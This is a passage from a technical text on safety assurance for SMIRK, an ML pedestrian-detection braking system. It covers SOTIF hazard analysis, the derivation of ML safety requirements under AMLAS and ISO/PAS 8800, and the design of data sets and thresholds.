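Both ratings are open to question. At 70 km/h, SMIRK's four-second threshold is about 78 metres from the pedestrian. An attentive driver who reacts in 1.5 seconds and brakes firmly (at 8 m/s²) stops in about 53 metres, so could stop in time. But the rating is much less convincing for a distracted driver, who is far more likely to need an emergency brake. The people most obviously at risk from ghost braking are those in a car behind, but SMIRK's ODD contains no other traffic, so the severity rating fits a real road better than it fits that ODD.

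### Where to look for triggering conditions

Engineers often start by dividing the system into sensing, planning and acting, and asking what makes each part perform badly. The 2022 standard has separate subclauses for planning algorithms, for sensors and actuators, and for misuse. Sensing usually yields the most candidate conditions. ISO mentions the optical properties of the windscreen and vibration where a sensor is mounted, and *A Comparative Evaluation of Large Vision-Language Models for 2D Object Detection* (2026) mentions severe glare and low visibility. SMIRK's planning software assumes constant motion when it calculates the time to collision, so it may react late to a child who suddenly starts running. An example for acting is a wet road, which lengthens the stopping distance. This breakdown works well for parts whose weaknesses engineers already understand, but it helps less inside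 a neural network, which has no separate part for recognising legs or ignoring shadows that an engineer could examine.

Guide words make the questioning more systematic. The technique comes from the chemical industry, where engineers apply words such as "no", "late", "more" and "other than" to every intended action. For SMIRK's brake command, "no" gives the missed pedestrian and "other than" gives braking for a cone. "Late" gives a case that a team could easily overlook if it had only the two hazard names, in which the car recognises the person too late to stop. Guide words are quick to apply and good for finding forgotten kinds of misbehaviour, but not for finding their causes. A team could write down "no braking" without ever thinking of reflective strips.

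A fault tree starts from a hazard and works down to the combinations of causes that would produce it. Traditionally the causes are broken parts. *Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems using Machine Learning*, a Siemens case study by Zeller, added "deficiencies", each combining an insufficiency with its triggering condition. The test system was a small rover with ultrasonic distance sensors and a learned pedestrian detector. Its two hazards, collision and unintended stop, closely match SMIRK's. The analysis looks for the smallest sets of causes that are enough to produce a hazard, because these show where a safeguard is missing.

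Such a tree for SMIRK would show that one wrong "no" from the radar, the pedestrian detector, the anomaly detector or the hand-written rules is enough to miss a pedestrian. SMIRK brakes for a cone only if the pedestrian detector makes a mistake that the anomaly detector and the rules both fail to catch. This design makes sense if the driver can compensate for a missed pedestrian but not for ghost braking, so the doubtful controllability rating matters.

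A fault tree contains only the causes the analysts thought of. Zeller also had no method for assigning probabilities to deficiencies, so the tree could show which combinations are dangerous but not how often they occur.

*System-theoretic process analysis* (STPA), developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, focuses on how a system is controlled rather than on broken parts. Analysts list the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that lead to them, then diagram who or what controls each part of the system and what feedback each controller receives. They consider four ways each control action could be unsafe: the controller does not give it, gives it when it is dangerous, gives it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or continues it for too long or stops it too soon. Finally, they look for scenarios that would lead to each of these unsafe cases.

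STPA is good at finding hazards that arise from interactions between components. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) points out that surrounding conditions can produce an unsafe action even when every component in a control loop works properly. For instance, an emergency braking system may brake at full force while the driver is already steering round a pedestrian, and the two responses, though each reasonable, may be unsafe together. ISO's 2021 draft included guidance on using STPA for SOTIF. However, STPA takes a lot of work and does not identify which images a particular network will misread.

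### Using data from the road

Accident records show conditions that have hurt people and give some indication of how common those conditions are. But the records mostly describe human drivers, who do not usually brake hard for a cone or overlook someone because of reflective strips, so mistakes peculiar to learned detectors are hard to find in them.

The SMIRK team went through the simulator's catalogue of objects instead of using accident statistics or long-term traffic observation. This was reasonable for a system that would never leave the simulator, but it limited the team to the people the software company had modelled. All the children in the catalogue were boys and all the road workers were men.

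Recordings from cars in use can reveal conditions that nobody had catalogued. *From Operational Design Domain to Action* (2026) proposes, as future work, labelling such recordings by driving conditions and by 21 types of driving behaviour, so that developers can see which combinations their cars have not yet encountered. The same scheme combines conditions with behaviours to generate test scenarios before any car is on the road. Ghost braking is easy to spot in a recording, but a missed pedestrian may leave no obvious trace if the driver brakes in time. Finding those cases requires comparing the detector's output with another sensor or with human labels.

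Once a team suspects that a condition triggers a hazard, it can measure the condition's effect. Patel and Jung (2026) did this for rain and distance in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, using a detector that finds cars with lidar, a laser sensor. The detector discards results that are too uncertain. They set the cut-off in one condition so that wrong detections stayed below a chosen share of the detections kept, then used the same cut-off in another condition.

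In one comparison, the cut-off was set in clear weather, with a limit of 10% wrong detections. The average share of wrong detections was 9% in clear weather and 17% in rain. A standard measure of how well the uncertainty score separates right from wrong detections only changed from 0.844 to 0.856, so a team watching only that measure would have seen no problem.

The result is weaker than it looks, because successive images from the same drive are nearly identical. When Patel and Jung treated each recorded drive as one observation, only 5 of their 240 tests gave a verdict either way. If every drive is free of wrong detections, the number needed to show that the share is below a limit $\alpha$, with error probability $\delta'$, is at least

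$$n \ge \frac{\ln \delta'}{\ln(1-\alpha)}$$

For a limit of 1% and $\delta' = 0.025$, that comes to 368 drives in the rain, but the test set had between 9 and 12. The rainy drives also took place in different locations and traffic from the clear ones, so the rain may not have caused the difference. To rule out a condition as a trigger, a team needs far more recordings of it than public data sets usually hold.

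### Language models as analysts

Much of this work is filling in long tables, and several groups have tried using large language models to do it. In *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models*, Qi, Zhao and colleagues (2023) used an early version of ChatGPT for STPA on an emergency brake. They found that ChatGPT was unreliable without human intervention but could outperform human experts with careful design.

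The best error rates come from Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SAFARI*. They collected 3,000 hazard analyses by certified engineers from industrial car projects and tested nine language models on 1,000 of them. Every case concerned the same malfunction, unintended acceleration or torque, in different traffic situations. The models had to describe the hazardous event, then rate exposure, severity and controllability, which determine the ASIL.

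The models were poor at the ratings. GPT-5.5 had the best ASIL score, 0.261 out of 1, with every class weighted equally. A few hand-written rules scored 0.171, and on controllability they beat 13 of the 18 combinations of model and prompt. Pooled over all the models, 14.9% of the cases that engineers had rated ASIL A, B or C were rated QM, which would remove the special safety requirements. The share rose to 41.0% when Wu and colleagues asked the models to write out their reasoning first.

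The model also rated some hazards too high. In one case, a car was already slowing from 40 km/h when a person crossed 33 metres ahead. The engineers considered this easy to control and assigned ASIL B, but the model rated it as hard to control and assigned ASIL D.

The written descriptions were better in some respects. Most models identified the people at risk almost perfectly, but none scored above 0.20 out of 1 for matching the engineers' account of how the event unfolds. The models tended to leave out bends, slippery surfaces, poor visibility and the position of other traffic. This is a serious weakness for SOTIF, because these details are often the triggering conditions. Newer models may do better. The benchmark covers malfunctions under ISO 26262, not functional insufficiencies, but it involves much the same controllability judgement as the SMIRK team had to make.

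Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, tackled omissions by having ordinary software create a blank entry for every control action and each of STPA's four types of unsafe control action. The language model must fill in each entry or explain why it does not apply. Across an emergency brake, a medical pump and a drone landing system, the average number of unsafe control actions per system still ranged from 45 with GPT-4o to 183 with Claude Sonnet 4. The study had no expert list for comparison, so the longer output may be more thorough or just more repetitive. Results for fault trees are more limited. Shetiya, Garikapati and Sohoni (2025), in *Fault Tree Analysis Generation Using Generative Artificial Intelligence*, used an open-source model to generate fault trees for a sensor and said that this does not solve the entire problem.

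A more promising use is to have AI propose scenarios that a simulator can check. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* counts a scenario as a triggering condition only if running it makes the system violate a safety constraint. A poor suggestion then wastes computing time but is not recorded as a finding. The framework describes scenes as layouts of objects on a grid, which suits blocked views and narrow passages but probably not glare or unusual clothing.

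On this evidence, language models can help engineers think of more possibilities, but engineers should make the risk ratings themselves.

### Choosing a response

After the analysis, the team decides for each condition whether to accept the risk, improve the function, restrict the ODD or hand control to the driver. The four conditions below illustrate this choice for a braking system like SMIRK. They follow from SMIRK's published design, not from the project's own hazard analysis.

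| Triggering condition | What goes wrong | Result | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cone stands in the lane | The detector takes it for a person | Ghost braking | Improve the function |
| Low sun shines into the camera | The person disappears in the glare | Missed pedestrian | Restrict the ODD |
| Mud covers the lens while driving | The detector gets no usable image | Missed pedestrian | Hand over to the driver |
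| A person steps out 10 metres ahead | The car cannot stop in time | Collision despite braking | Accept the remaining risk |

To keep the system from mistaking a cone for a person, developers can add training images of objects that are not people and make it reject images unlike the training data. SMIRK does both because Borg and colleagues expected cones and similar shapes to appear, even though their ODD allows no objects except a pedestrian. If the rejection is too strict, the car will ignore real people in unusual clothes, so the team has to recheck the hazard of missing a pedestrian.

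SMIRK's ODD already excludes low sun by requiring the sun to be overhead. A real car could enforce that limit by calculating the sun's position from the time and its location. Sometimes the function can be improved instead of restricted. For example, Patel and colleagues describe a car positioning system that recognises poor visibility in fog and adjusts its calculations.

Mud is different because it can block the lens in the middle of a journey. The car then has to detect the blockage, switch the function off and tell the driver. SMIRK could not tell the driver, since it runs in the background with no driver interface. A warning may be enough for a driver who is already steering, but someone who has been letting the car drive itself needs time to take over.

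In the last case even a perfect detector would not prevent the collision. At 70 km/h, a car that brakes instantly at 8 m/s² is still doing about 53 km/h after 10 metres. Braking reduces the force of the impact, and the team might accept the remaining risk if such encounters are rare enough to meet its acceptance criterion. The team could also limit the system to speeds up to 40 km/h, at which the same braking stops the car in about 8 metres, but then the system would be off at normal country-road speeds.

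### What a narrow ODD costs

Because SMIRK's limits are tight, Borg and colleagues could go through the scenarios systematically. They combined four walking speeds, seven angles and ten distances for people crossing from each side, then added 56 scenarios with people walking along the road. This gave 616 scenarios for each of eight pedestrian figures, or 4,928 in all. Adding three levels each of rain, sunlight and road curvature would raise the total to 133,056. Allowing any two of the original 4,928 scenarios to happen together would give about 12 million pairs. The 4,928 scenarios only sample a continuous range of speeds and positions, but a small team can run all of them and examine the failures.

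With such a narrow ODD, the analysis applies to very few real journeys. Some of the limits also cannot be enforced. A car can switch a function off at dusk or above a certain speed, but it cannot prevent a second pedestrian from appearing or the first one from breaking into a run. Excluding those events from the ODD shortens the analysis but does not make the road safer. For a product, the team would have to put them back in the ODD and address them. Drivers may not know the limits either, and relying on the brake after dark is an example of the foreseeable misuse that SOTIF covers.

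Broad labels such as "clear weather" can be misleading too. *When and How Severely* (2026) studied driving models that turn images and language into driving actions. It found that the amount of image noise a model could tolerate varied with the driving scenario, and that the scenarios in which a model tolerated the most noise were not those with the fewest severe failures. The paper therefore recommends that an ODD specify, for each scenario, the noise level at which driving becomes unsafe and the severity of the resulting failures.

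## Turning a vehicle-level safety requirement into requirements on the model

After the hazard workshop, the SMIRK team had two hazards, missed pedestrians and ghost braking, and one vehicle-level safety requirement, "brake if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent". Nobody can train or test a neural network directly against that requirement, because the network takes a camera image and outputs boxes with confidence scores. The first two stages of AMLAS cover translating the vehicle-level requirement into requirements on the model.

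### Deciding what the ML component is responsible for

In stage 1 the team works out which part of each vehicle-level requirement the ML component has to fulfil. Hawkins and colleagues want the resulting component requirements to contain no ML terms or metrics. In their example, an object detection component has to identify people on or near a crossing, in their correct position, when the car is 50 metres away. A team could give the same requirement to a laser scanner with conventional software.

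How well the component must perform depends on the rest of the system, including the people who check its output. An X-ray screening program can have looser requirements if a clinician independently examines every image. But people tend to trust automated advice too readily, so a human check may be less effective than it appears.

The vehicle-level requirements should also state how much risk is acceptable. Hawkins and colleagues suggest taking that figure from the performance of an existing system, from an established standard or from the judgement of experts and users. SMIRK's requirement has no such figure, and its phrase "if and only if", read literally, permits no errors.

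SMIRK's ML component only has to detect whether the object ahead is a pedestrian, because the radar software determines whether a collision is imminent. The ML component therefore cannot compensate if the radar misses someone, so a complete vehicle project would need a separate requirement on the radar.

### The semantic gap

In stage 2 the team turns the allocated requirement into ML safety requirements, which developers can measure on a model. AMLAS makes two kinds compulsory. Performance requirements set quantities such as the share of pedestrians the model must detect. Robustness requirements cover how well the model performs on input that differs somewhat from the training data, such as a different pose or light level.

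Hawkins and colleagues use the term *semantic gap* for the difference between what people intend a component to do and the explicit requirements that developers build and test against. A human driver told to watch out for pedestrians knows that this includes a person in a wheelchair, and judges from moment to moment how much risk is tolerable. When an ML component takes over the task, the developers have to write down in advance who counts as a pedestrian and how much risk is tolerable.

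Metrics leave out much of what matters for safety. Misreading a 40 mph sign as 30 mph is less dangerous than misreading it as 70 mph, but a plain error count weights them equally. Hawkins and colleagues also warn that a model can meet a target on one measure and still behave in unintended ways.

SMIRK has good examples of the gap. Its tests compare the box that the model draws with the correct box around the pedestrian, using *intersection over union* (IoU):

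$$\text{IoU} = \frac{\text{area where the boxes overlap}}{\text{total area that the boxes cover}}$$

The tests count a box as a false positive if its IoU is below 0.5. Borg and colleagues show a case with an IoU of 0.4, in which the model found a real pedestrian but drew the box much too large. Braking would be right if that person were in the car's path, so a false positive in the model tests doesn't necessarily mean ghost braking on the road.

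"Accuracy" is also hard to define. It normally means the share of all answers, positive and negative, that are right, but an image contains endless places without a pedestrian, so nobody can count the correct negatives. The SMIRK tests instead divide the number of correct detections by the number of images, including images without a pedestrian. Even a perfect detector would therefore score only about 96% on the project's verification data. If a tenth of the images in a data set had no pedestrian, the same detector would score 90% and fail SMIRK's 93% requirement.

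### The SMIRK chain

Borg and colleagues split the vehicle-level requirement at the words "if and only if". For the "if" part, the component must identify pedestrians in all valid scenarios when the radar software calculates a time to collision below four seconds. For the "only if" part, it must reject false-positive input that does not resemble the training data. They then set six performance requirements, which apply to people on or close to the road once the time to collision is below four seconds.

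| What the requirement limits | Limit | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in identifying pedestrians | 93% | 80 m |
| Missed pedestrians | At most 7% | 50 m |
| False positives | At most 0.1% per image, or one in 1,000 images | 80 m |
| Repeated misses | In 99% of sequences of five images, at most one image with a missed pedestrian | 80 m |
| Error in the pedestrian's position | At most 50 cm | 80 m |
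| Processing speed | At least 10 images per second | – |

Four robustness requirements, none with its own numerical target, cover pedestrians within 50 metres. The component must perform as required in every situation in the ODD and identify people in any upright pose and of any size or appearance.

The meaning changes at several points along this chain. When "all valid scenarios" becomes 93%, the project starts to tolerate missed pedestrians. The "only if" requirement is narrower than the original wording because it covers only objects that look unfamiliar. A shop dummy that closely resembles the people in the training images could still cause ghost braking. The limit on false positives partly closes this gap because it applies to both familiar and unfamiliar objects.

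For a stationary person, the four-second point at top speed is 78 metres away, just inside the 80-metre range. If the person is running towards the car at 15 km/h, the point is about 94 metres away, where none of the numerical detection limits apply. A review should find this kind of mismatch, although here it does little harm because the gap closes to 80 metres in about 0.6 seconds and the car still has room to stop.

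### Where the thresholds came from

An example in the AMLAS guidance requires a component to identify any person in a defined area with an accuracy of at least 0.93. The example draws on *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings* (Gauerhof, Hawkins and Picardi, 2020). Hawkins and colleagues do not derive 0.93 from an accident rate or a braking calculation, and they state that the examples in AMLAS only clarify the guidance.

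Borg and colleagues adapted their performance requirements from Gauerhof and colleagues, partly so that other researchers could compare results. The limits on misses and false positives also drew on earlier work by Henriksson and others. The 50 cm limit on position error also appears in AMLAS, again as an illustration. The processing speed requirement was based on the reasoning that reacting faster than ten times a second would hardly shorten the total braking distance, since doubling that rate would save only about 1 metre at 70 km/h.

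The four-second threshold is better justified. It comes from PeVi, an earlier pedestrian detection system whose architecture SMIRK follows, and Borg and colleagues checked it against the car's ability to stop by calculating braking distances at different speeds.

They report validating the 93% figure empirically, first in a feasibility analysis and later in system tests. A feasibility analysis can show that developers can build a detector that reaches 93%, but not that 93% is safe. The system tests do not settle this either, because in all 25 planned pedestrian scenarios SMIRK recognised the person in the first image after the time to collision fell below four seconds. The tests therefore show how the car behaves when the detector makes no relevant misses, but provide little evidence of how it behaves with a detector that only just meets the requirement.

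The 93% figure could still be acceptable, because the driver remains responsible for braking and stage 1 allows a team to take that into account. But someone would have to estimate how often drivers fail to react and how often SMIRK would fail at the same time, then decide whether the resulting number of collisions is tolerable. Borrowing a number was a reasonable way to try out the whole process in a simulator project. A carmaker that copied it into a product would have no safety reason for choosing 93% over 90% or 99%.

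### Misses that come in runs

The five-frame rule is the one most closely tied to safety on the road. Five images cover half a second of driving. In the published design, one image that passes every check is enough to start braking, so a single miss has little effect, but a long run of misses can be fatal.

Suppose that the detector misses a pedestrian in each image with probability $p$, and that the misses are independent, like separate throws of a die. The chance of two or more misses in five images is then

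$$1-(1-p)^5-5p(1-p)^4$$

Setting $p = 0.07$, the limit on missed pedestrians within 50 metres, gives 4.2%. The written rule allows only 1%, which would require $p$ to be about 3.3%. A detector can satisfy both requirements, so they do not contradict each other, but the 7% limit would be redundant within 50 metres if misses were independent.

Real misses are not independent. Two images taken a tenth of a second apart show the same person in almost the same place, with the same clothes, light and background. If the network misses someone in one image, it will probably miss them in the next. In SMIRK, misses are also linked because once the anomaly detector rejects an object, the system keeps rejecting it in every later image.

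The project's test results show that misses cluster within image sequences. On the verification data, the detector and the anomaly detector together missed the pedestrian in 1.9% of images taken from within 80 metres. If misses were independent, about 0.34% of five-image sequences would contain two or more, but Borg and colleagues found that 2.3% did, nearly seven times as many. Their test reports also use a limit of 3% for such sequences instead of the written 1%, so the component passed a requirement that it would have failed as written.

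An average miss rate does not show how the misses are distributed. The table below compares three imaginary detectors. The last column uses 28 images because a car travelling at 70 km/h and braking at 8 m/s² can still stop in time if it recognises a stationary person in any of roughly the first 28 images after the four-second point.

| Imaginary detector | Images with a miss | Five-image sequences with two or more misses | People missed in all 28 images |
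|---|---|---|---|
| Misses 7% of images at random | 7% | 4.2% | Practically none |
| Never detects 7% of people, always detects the rest | 7% | 7% | 7% |
| Never detects 1% of people, always detects the rest | 1% | 1% | 1% |

The first two detectors have the same miss rate, but the car would stop for practically everyone with one and fail to brake for one person in 14 with the other. The five-frame rule rejects both, even though random misses would hardly matter on the road. The third detector consistently misses one person in a hundred, yet it meets every numerical limit on misses. It breaks the requirement to identify people whatever their appearance, but that requirement has no threshold, so the test result depends on whether the data include the people the detector misses.

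Clustering of errors, by contrast, makes ghost braking less frequent. A car approaching a cone at constant speed takes 40 images in four seconds. With independent false positives in 0.1% of those images, it would brake in about 4% of approaches. If the same number of errors all came from a few confusing cones, it could brake in as few as 0.1% of approaches.

How strict the false-positive limit is also depends on the mix of images in the test. About 97% of SMIRK's verification images contain a pedestrian. A component could therefore falsely report a pedestrian in roughly 3% of the images without one and still stay at the limit of 0.1% of all images. At that rate, if errors were independent, the car would brake in about 70% of its approaches to a cone. A separate limit for images without pedestrians would prevent this.

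### Checking the requirements by review or simulation

The last technical task in stage 2 is to validate the ML safety requirements, which means checking that a model meeting them would make the vehicle behave as intended. Hawkins and colleagues name two common methods, expert review and simulation.

The formal inspection of SMIRK's requirements followed the Fagan method. The lead authors gave each reviewer a checklist and a perspective suited to their expertise. The reviewers' findings led to two new robustness requirements, covering pedestrians' size and appearance. Both matter for children, who take up fewer pixels than adults at the same distance.

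The team also used capture–recapture, which ecologists use to estimate animal populations, to judge how much work remained. If one reviewer finds ten problems, another finds eight, and four are the same, the estimated total is $10 \times 8 / 4 = 20$. The two reviewers have found 14 different problems, so about six remain. The estimate covers only problems that reviewers can notice, so it leaves out a borrowed threshold that everyone accepts without question.

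To validate the ML safety requirements by simulation, engineers build a system that meets them and observe how it behaves in a set of driving scenarios. The system need not contain a trained model. A team could replace SMIRK's detector with a program that receives the pedestrian's true position and is built to make as many errors as the requirements allow, at random in some runs and in long sequences in others. If the car hits people while the program stays within those limits, the limits are wrong. This test would have addressed the question that SMIRK's system tests left open, and a team can run it before collecting any training images.

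Stage 2 may also expose problems in the vehicle-level analysis. AMLAS requires a safety analysis of the model's outputs. The team must report any new kind of failure to the people responsible for the vehicle-level analysis, who may need to change a hazard's rating.

### Working down from an acceptable risk

The alternative to borrowing a threshold is to calculate it from the vehicle-level risk. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, outline this for a car that has to recognise stop signs:

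1. Decide how many stop signs the car may miss per 1,000 miles, for example by comparison with a careful and competent human driver.
2. Divide by the number of stop signs the car will meet in that distance, which gives the acceptable chance of missing any one sign.
3. Use the camera's frame rate and the decision software's rules to work out in how many images the detector must find each sign.
4. Use the car's speed and its worst-case braking to work out how far away detection must start.

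The resulting requirement is to detect a stop sign in its correct location in 95% of images taken within 80 metres of it. Two more requirements limit false detections to less than 1% per image and position errors to 1.2 metres. Paterson and colleagues do not give the acceptable number of misses or the number of signs, so a reader can follow the method but cannot check the 95% figure.

They then combine the three requirements into one for the model, a *mean average precision* (mAP) of at least 0.90. Average precision summarises how many of the real signs a detector finds and how many of its reports are correct, across all possible confidence thresholds. "Mean" refers to averaging over types of object when there is more than one. For robustness, the model must maintain this score across stated levels of rain, fog, glare, ambient light, obscured signs and damaged signs. These levels give 1,728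 combinations.

Meeting the mAP threshold does not guarantee that the detector meets the original requirements. A detector that finds 90% of the signs, never finds the other 10% and makes no false reports has an average precision of 0.90. It passes the model requirement but misses twice as many signs as the 95% requirement permits. Paterson and colleagues say that the team has to justify the mAP threshold by showing that all three original requirements hold, but keeping three separate limits would be simpler and would fit their remark that a single value is rarely enough for safety.

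### Clause 9 of ISO/PAS 8800

Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, works through the same stop-sign example for the British standards body BSI. Clause 9 of ISO/PAS 8800 covers much the same material as the first two AMLAS stages. Developers must trace each refined safety requirement either to something outside the AI system, such as an allocated requirement or a critical scenario, or to a possible cause of a functional insufficiency. They must also justify the refined requirements as a reasonable way to meet the allocated ones or control the insufficiencies.

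Tracing a requirement is easier than justifying it. SMIRK's 93% requirement traces to the braking requirement, but 80% or 99% would too. An assessor who checks only that the links exist would accept any of these figures.

ISO/PAS 8800 gives more explicit instructions than AMLAS for handling an AI system that does not fully meet its requirements, or meets them only for some kinds of input. Developers have to tell the vehicle-level team, which can then add a safeguard or restrict the ODD.

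The document devotes about a page to metrics, measurements and threshold design, and an annex lists typical performance metrics, but the choice of numbers is left to the project. ISO explains in the introduction that it is not possible to give detailed requirements for reaching an acceptably low risk because AI has so many applications and the technology changes so quickly.

The BSI example also shows why someone should review a requirement's wording as well as its numbers. Where no stop sign exists, the component "shall not detect a stop sign with a probability > 99% per frame". The literal wording would allow false detections in up to 99% of frames. Hawkins presumably means that the component must correctly report no sign more than 99% of the time, since the parallel requirement in Paterson and colleagues limits false detections to less than 1%.

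### A worked derivation for lane detection

*A Case Study on Defining Traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements* (Shahbeigi, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025), from York, gives the most explicit calculation. It argues that AMLAS does not prescribe how to specify safety requirements for machine learning in practice, and works through the example of a car that keeps itself in the centre of a motorway lane. The car travels at 31 metres a second (112 km/h). The probability that it leaves the safe part of its lane, or fails in a similar way, must be below $10^{-8}$ per hour, which is less than once in 100 million hours.

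From this they derive that the perception software's estimate of the car's sideways position may not be wrong by more than 0.66 metres for more than 143 images in a row. The model that detects lane markings must have an accuracy of at least 0.889, a recall (the share of real markings it finds) above 0.910, and a precision (the share of reported markings that are real) above 0.995.

Shahbeigi and colleagues take runs of errors seriously. They assume that an error becomes more likely as a run continues, by a factor of 1.05 per image, and require the probability of 143 errors in a row to stay below $6 \times 10^{-10}$. This gives a maximum error rate of 2.7% per image. The figure follows if one multiplies the probabilities for all 143 images:

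$$\prod_{i=0}^{142} 1.05^{\,i}\,p < 6 \times 10^{-10} \quad\Rightarrow\quad p < 0.027$$

But with $p = 0.027$ the individual factors exceed 1 after about 75 images, which is impossible for a probability, so the 2.7% is not a sound bound. Shahbeigi and colleagues do not use it as the final accuracy threshold. They use engineering judgement to set the minimum accuracy at 0.889, after weighing other safeguards in the car and the results of offline tests. This allows 11.1% errors, about four times the original 2.7%.

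The position requirement limits the *mean squared error* to 0.66 metres, but squared errors are measured in square metres. A mean squared error of 0.66 square metres corresponds to a typical error of about 0.81 metres, which exceeds the intended limit.

These mistakes are visible because the chain is written out with its numbers, whereas nobody can check the arithmetic behind SMIRK's 93%. The case study also offers a template in which each requirement on the component states its context, condition, metric, limit, number of consecutive images, probability of failure and confidence. SMIRK's five-frame rule has nearly all of these but no confidence level, so it does not specify how much test data is needed to show that the 1% limit holds.

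Shahbeigi and colleagues treat robustness differently from AMLAS. They divide the ODD into smaller sets of conditions, such as sun and rain, until the sets cover every condition that affects the model, and apply the performance requirements to each set. This would add numbers to SMIRK's robustness requirements, which have none. If the team had included clothing among the conditions, a detector that missed most people in one type of clothing would fail, even if it did well on everyone else.

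They also distinguish intermittent errors from systematic failures, which recur whenever a certain input appears. They require developers to remove systematic failures, however low the error rate, and to repeat the safety process if testing reveals a reproducible failure. Applied to SMIRK, this would rule out the imaginary detector that always misses the same one person in a hundred, even though it meets every numerical limit on misses.

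## Preparing the data and testing the model

A team cannot discover that a detector always misses certain people unless the data include them. Stages 3 to 5 of AMLAS cover the data, training and independent testing of the model.

### Four properties of the data

For stage 3, Hawkins and colleagues ask for requirements on four properties of the data. Data are relevant if they match the conditions in which the model will work, and complete if they cover all the ways those conditions vary. They are accurate if the labels and measurements are correct. Balance concerns the number of examples of each kind, such as men and women.

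Borg and colleagues wrote 20 data requirements for SMIRK, largely adapted from Gauerhof and colleagues. The table gives one for each property, with an ML safety requirement that it supports.

| Property | SMIRK data requirement | ML safety requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant | Every image shows a road environment that matches the ODD | Identify pedestrians in all valid scenarios |
| Complete | The images cover all distances to crossing pedestrians from 10 to 100 m | 93% accuracy within 80 m |
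| Accurate | No labelled box is more than 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that holds the whole pedestrian | Position error of at most 50 cm |
| Balanced | Each relevant class and feature has enough samples to be fair with respect to age | Identify pedestrians in all valid scenarios |

The link in the third row is that a network trained on loose boxes learns to draw loose boxes, which makes its estimate of the person's position less accurate. For someone half a metre wide, the 10% margin is 5 centimetres, a tenth of the 50 centimetres that the requirement allows. The balance requirement is vaguer because it sets no number, so an assessor cannot tell from the wording how many children would be enough.

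Borg and colleagues recorded the links in a matrix, with a row for each ML safety requirement and a column for each data requirement. The matrix has only 19 columns. It leaves out the requirement that the data contain both positive and negative examples (images with and without a pedestrian), although this requirement is directly relevant to ghost braking.

The matrix also marks the five-image rule, which limits repeated misses, as unrelated to the data, but this is doubtful because the car stood still in every recorded scenario. A pedestrian moved at most 40 centimetres between successive images, whereas a car at top speed would move about 2 metres. Successive images in the data are therefore more alike than they would be on a real approach, and SMIRK's results on repeated misses apply to a stationary car.

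Two medical examples from Hawkins and colleagues show how much these properties matter. In one, 93.6% of the patients in the data for a DeepMind model of kidney failure were men, so its reported accuracy may not hold for women. In the other, three eye specialists first labelled each image by majority vote, then revised the labels by settling their disagreements case by case. The same model made 30% fewer errors with the revised labels.

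Completeness is the hardest property to check because each type of condition multiplies the number of combinations to consider. Hawkins and colleagues give an example with 43 road signs, seven times of day, seven kinds of weather and eight levels of obstruction, which makes 16,856 combinations. A systematic check might reveal that the data contain no images of a half-hidden 40 mph sign in light rain early in the morning. The team must then collect such images or explain why it doesn't need them.

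### Three data sets and eight human figures

AMLAS requires three separate data sets. Developers train and tune the model on the development data and compare finished candidates on the internal test data. Independent testers use the verification data once the developers consider the model ready for release.

The developers must know nothing about the verification data. If they know which image the model fails on, they can produce a model that handles that image and still fails on similar ones. Hawkins and colleagues want the testers, unlike the developers, to look for realistic ways to break the model. Verification data should therefore include combinations of difficult conditions that are rare in normal driving.

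SMIRK's data come from the 4,928 pedestrian scenarios, with the same 616 movements for each of the eight human figures, and from 100 scenarios with simple objects. Each of the five objects crosses the road 20 times, from either side and at ten distances. Borg and colleagues gave each data set its own figures and objects:

| Data set | People | Objects |
|---|---|---|
| Development | Man in casual clothes, woman in business casual, man in business clothes | Cylinder |
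| Internal test | Woman in casual clothes, man in business casual | Sphere, cone |
| Verification | Woman in business clothes, child, male road worker | Cube, pyramid |

This split tests whether a detector trained on three adults can recognise people it has never seen, including a child. A random split would have been a much weaker test, because almost identical images of the same figure would have ended up in both training and testing. Borg and colleagues also kept all images from one sequence together when they divided the development data. But all three sets use the same road, weather and 616 movements, and apart from the child, the test includes little meant to make the model fail.

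The split also conflicts with the data requirements. Hawkins and colleagues want evidence that each of the three sets meets them, but none of the sets meets the SMIRK requirement that the data include every type of pedestrian in the ODD. Borg and colleagues checked the balance across all the data, where children make up 12.5% of the pedestrian figures, close to the share of under-20s among pedestrians killed in Sweden (12%). The development data contain no children. The simulator's catalogue has only one child, so the team could either train on children or test on an unfamiliar child. A carmaker would need data on enough different children to do both.

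### Why simulated data lack negative examples

Photographs of real roads contain many things that are not pedestrians, such as trees, signposts and shadows, and a network trained on them learns to ignore these things without anyone planning it. In SMIRK's simulator, objects appear only if somebody scripts them, and the background hardly changes apart from moving clouds.

The team therefore had to add negative examples. About 1.75% of the development images show an empty road and 0.23% show the cylinder. Experiments during development showed that without the cylinder images, the network could not tell people from simple shapes. Borg and colleagues consider it an open question how to write data requirements for negative examples from a simulator.

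### Choosing a model and a confidence threshold

In stage 4 the developers choose a type of model, train several candidates and log the reasons for their decisions. Hawkins and colleagues treat the final choice as a trade-off, because different candidates may be best at different things.

The SMIRK team trained YOLOv5s, a small version of YOLOv5 with about 7.5 million parameters, from scratch in ten passes through the training images. Developers choose which version of the network to keep by scoring each one with a *fitness function*. YOLOv5's standard function uses average precision, which depends on how closely a predicted box must match the labelled one (the IoU threshold) to count as correct. The function gives a weight of 10% to average precision at a threshold of 0.5 and 90% to the mean of average precision over ten thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95.

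Borg and colleagues dropped the stricter values, which reward tight boxes, and used only the score at 0.5 because a simple measure is easier to explain in a safety case. This seems sensible for SMIRK, where the camera mainly has to establish whether the object is a person. However, the simplified function gives a miss at 90 metres the same weight as one at 20 metres. Borg and colleagues point out that a team could also build fairness or size into the function, but they decided against it.

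The developers then had to choose a confidence threshold. YOLOv5 gives every box a confidence score between 0 and 1, and SMIRK ignores boxes that score below the threshold. With a lower threshold, SMIRK detects more people but raises more false alarms. Borg and colleagues chose 0.448, which gave 0.1% false positives per image on the 27,843 development images they had set aside for tuning. That rate is exactly at the limit, although they mention a safety margin.

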